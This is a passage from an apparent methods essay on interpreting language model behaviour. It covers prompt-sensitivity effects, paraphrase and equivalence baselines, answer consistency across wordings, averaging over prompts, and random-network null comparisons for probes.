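| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 51.1 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 63.9 | 38.2 |
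| OLMo-3-7B | 71.1 | 69.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 99.7 | 56.7 |

These results may reflect the meaning of the option-A prompts, which used themes of primacy. A text about coming first is somewhat relevant to choosing the first answer. Meaningless prompts were worse at producing "A" answers in all four models, which supports this explanation. For accuracy, however, meaningless prompts did about as well as readable ones, which is better evidence that text can affect performance without conveying anything relevant.

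The search also selects for extreme effects. Each winning prompt came from about 96 candidates, so an ordinary irrelevant sentence probably has a much smaller effect. The prompts rarely worked on other tasks. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K with the prompt found for that benchmark, but 14.2% with the one found for medical questions. Some attempts to steer a model with an irrelevant prompt also failed. Qwen3.5-27B gave prime numbers 65.7% of the time when asked directly, but 15.4% of the time with the irrelevant prompt.

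Even so, the study gives reason not to infer a concept from the size of an effect. A 13-point gain in accuracy from a prompt would probably exceed any paraphrase baseline, but a reader would find nothing in the prompt that explains the gain. A researcher who tries dozens of wordings for a targeted edit and reports the strongest has run a similar search and may have found a similar quirk.

### When two prompts produce nearly the same output

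Suppose a researcher replaces "sadness" with "depression" in a set of prompts and finds an average JSD of 0.01. If rewording either prompt produces a JSD of only 0.001, changing the concept has ten times the effect, and the model probably distinguishes the two concepts even though the JSD is small. If rewording also produces 0.01, the researcher can't tell from this experiment whether the model distinguishes them.

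A claim of sameness needs a baseline to set the margin for what counts as a small difference, and an equivalence test to show that the measured difference falls within it. It also needs a positive control, because a model that answers "yes" to every version of a question will produce almost no divergence even between unrelated concepts.

The divergence also depends on which question is asked. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of asking whether a fair coin will land heads, and whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive. Both prompts ask for a 1 or a 0, and the ideal output for both is an even split. Kunievsky and Evans define intent as the distribution of responses that the user wants, so the two prompts share an intent. A model that splits its answers evenly on both has a divergence of zero, even if it can tell coins from numbers. Asking whether each is made of metal would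 probably produce different answers.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models how often a coin landed on heads and measured the probability that they gave to heads on the next flip. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads about 60% to 80%, whatever rate the prompt stated. But when the prompt listed a series of flips instead, Llama-3.1-8B moved towards the coin's true rate as the list grew. It could distinguish the coins when it was given flips, though not when it was given rates, so its similar answers to the prompts for 20% and 80% don't show that it treats the two coins as the same.

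### Whether an answer that depends on wording expresses a belief

If someone names two different cities as a country's capital depending on how the question is worded, we would hesitate to say that they believe either answer. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of test to BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word, using 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both lead to the same television network.

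Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer, or one minus the flip rate averaged over all pairs. For BERT-large, the average was 61.1%, even though Elazar and colleagues restricted its choices to plausible answers. How much the model seems to know depends heavily on how one counts:

| Requirement | Facts that BERT-large gets right |
|---|---|
| Correct with at least one wording | 65.7% |
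| Correct with the original wording | 48.1% |
| Correct with every wording | 29.5% |

Consistency isn't enough for knowledge, however. A program that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact, such as the same network for every television show, is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. An answer is evidence of a belief about *Homeland* only if it stays the same when the question is reworded and changes when the question is about a different show.

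Correct answers tended to go with consistent ones. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% for facts it got right with at least one wording, and 48.1% for the rest. The first figure was higher even though a model that gives many different answers has more chances to get one right, which should have lowered it.

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the test to other languages and found considerably lower consistency than in English. *UniArk* (2024) added a measure of consistency among correct predictions only, because the original measure ignores accuracy. That restriction makes sense when testing a model as a database of facts, but less so when testing for beliefs, which can be false. Kunievsky and Evans point out that a model trained only on economic data from 2020 might understand a question about 2023 and still give the same outdated answer to every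 version of it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states much more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is more belief-like the more accurate, coherent and uniform it is, and the more the model uses it to decide what to write. They leave open whether any language model has such representations.

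On this view, an answer that changes with the wording counts against belief but doesn't rule it out. The erratic model that always identifies the patient's gender has a stable internal representation even though its answers vary. Perfect consistency would also be too strict a standard for people, whose answers sometimes change when a researcher reverses the order of the labels. Without internal evidence, the most defensible claim is about behaviour, for example that a model gives a certain answer to 90% of the wordings.

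### Averaging over many prompts

Researchers can also do without a threshold. They can ask the same question in many ways, average the results, and treat the variation between wordings as uncertainty. If $p_k$ is the probability of an answer under wording $k$, the average and its standard error are

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \qquad\qquad SE = \frac{s_p}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $s_p$ is the standard deviation across the $K$ wordings.

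Gupta and colleagues used 50 wordings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model they tested favoured heads. Suppose a model gives heads an average probability of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 50 wordings. The standard error is about 0.014, so a few odd prompts can't explain the preference for heads. To study a concept such as gender, a researcher could compare the average across many descriptions of women with the average across many descriptions of men.

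For the coins with stated rates, Gupta and colleagues measured the total variation distance from the correct distribution under each wording and then averaged the distances. This average includes the model's sensitivity to wording, which averaging the probabilities first would cancel out. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 under half the wordings of a question about a fair coin and 0.3 under the other half. The average distance is 0.2, but the average probability is 0.5, which has a distance of zero. The average distance is the right measure of how far a typical answer is from the truth, but a claim about the model's overall tendency needs the average probability.

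Averaging can't remove a cause that all the wordings share. Every coin prompt compares the words "heads" and "tails", and Gupta and colleagues note that some models split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests that the word was less common in their training data. The preference for heads may therefore come more from the words than from any expectation about coins. Similarly, 50 descriptions of women will all contain words associated with women. The average also depends on which wordings the researcher chose, so another set of 50 might give a different result.

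### Prompt baselines and randomised networks

Researchers who study a model's internal states use a different kind of null. Its best-known illustration is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that similar false discoveries are common in research on neural networks, and proposes comparing the trained model with copies that have random parameters.

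The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to random networks. For example, the method might be to train a probe, a simple model that reads a property from a network's internal state. If probes on random networks do as well as the probe on the trained one, the probe's success is no evidence that the trained network learned the property. The p-value has the same form as in the rank test, with random networks in place of neutral rewordings.

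This null changed the results of three experiments in the paper, each with 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT model distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In the third experiment, a probe predicted the locations of places from the internal state of Pythia-160m. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and only the final layers of the trained model clearly outperformed their random counterparts.

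Prompt baselines and random networks rule out different explanations:

| Null | What stays the same | What changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | The trained model | The wording of the prompt | The model reacts this much to any similar rewording |
| Random networks | The prompts and the method of analysis | The model's parameters | The method finds this much without any learned computation |

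A probe for gender could pass the paraphrase test and fail the random-network test. "She" and "he" have different embeddings, and the difference can persist through many randomly initialized layers. The probe's output would then change with the patient's gender and stay nearly the same under paraphrase, even in an untrained network.

A trained model's answers may change a great deal after a gender swap while a random network's hardly change. This rules out the architecture as the explanation, but training may have made the model sensitive to wording in general. Only a comparison with paraphrases can test for that.

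*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes beating a random network as a low bar, and producing a larger divergence than a paraphrase does is also a low bar. A model that had learned to react to the word "she", without representing anyone's gender, could pass both tests. To rule this out, a researcher would have to vary how the prompt expresses gender and include prompts in which "she" refers to someone other than the patient.
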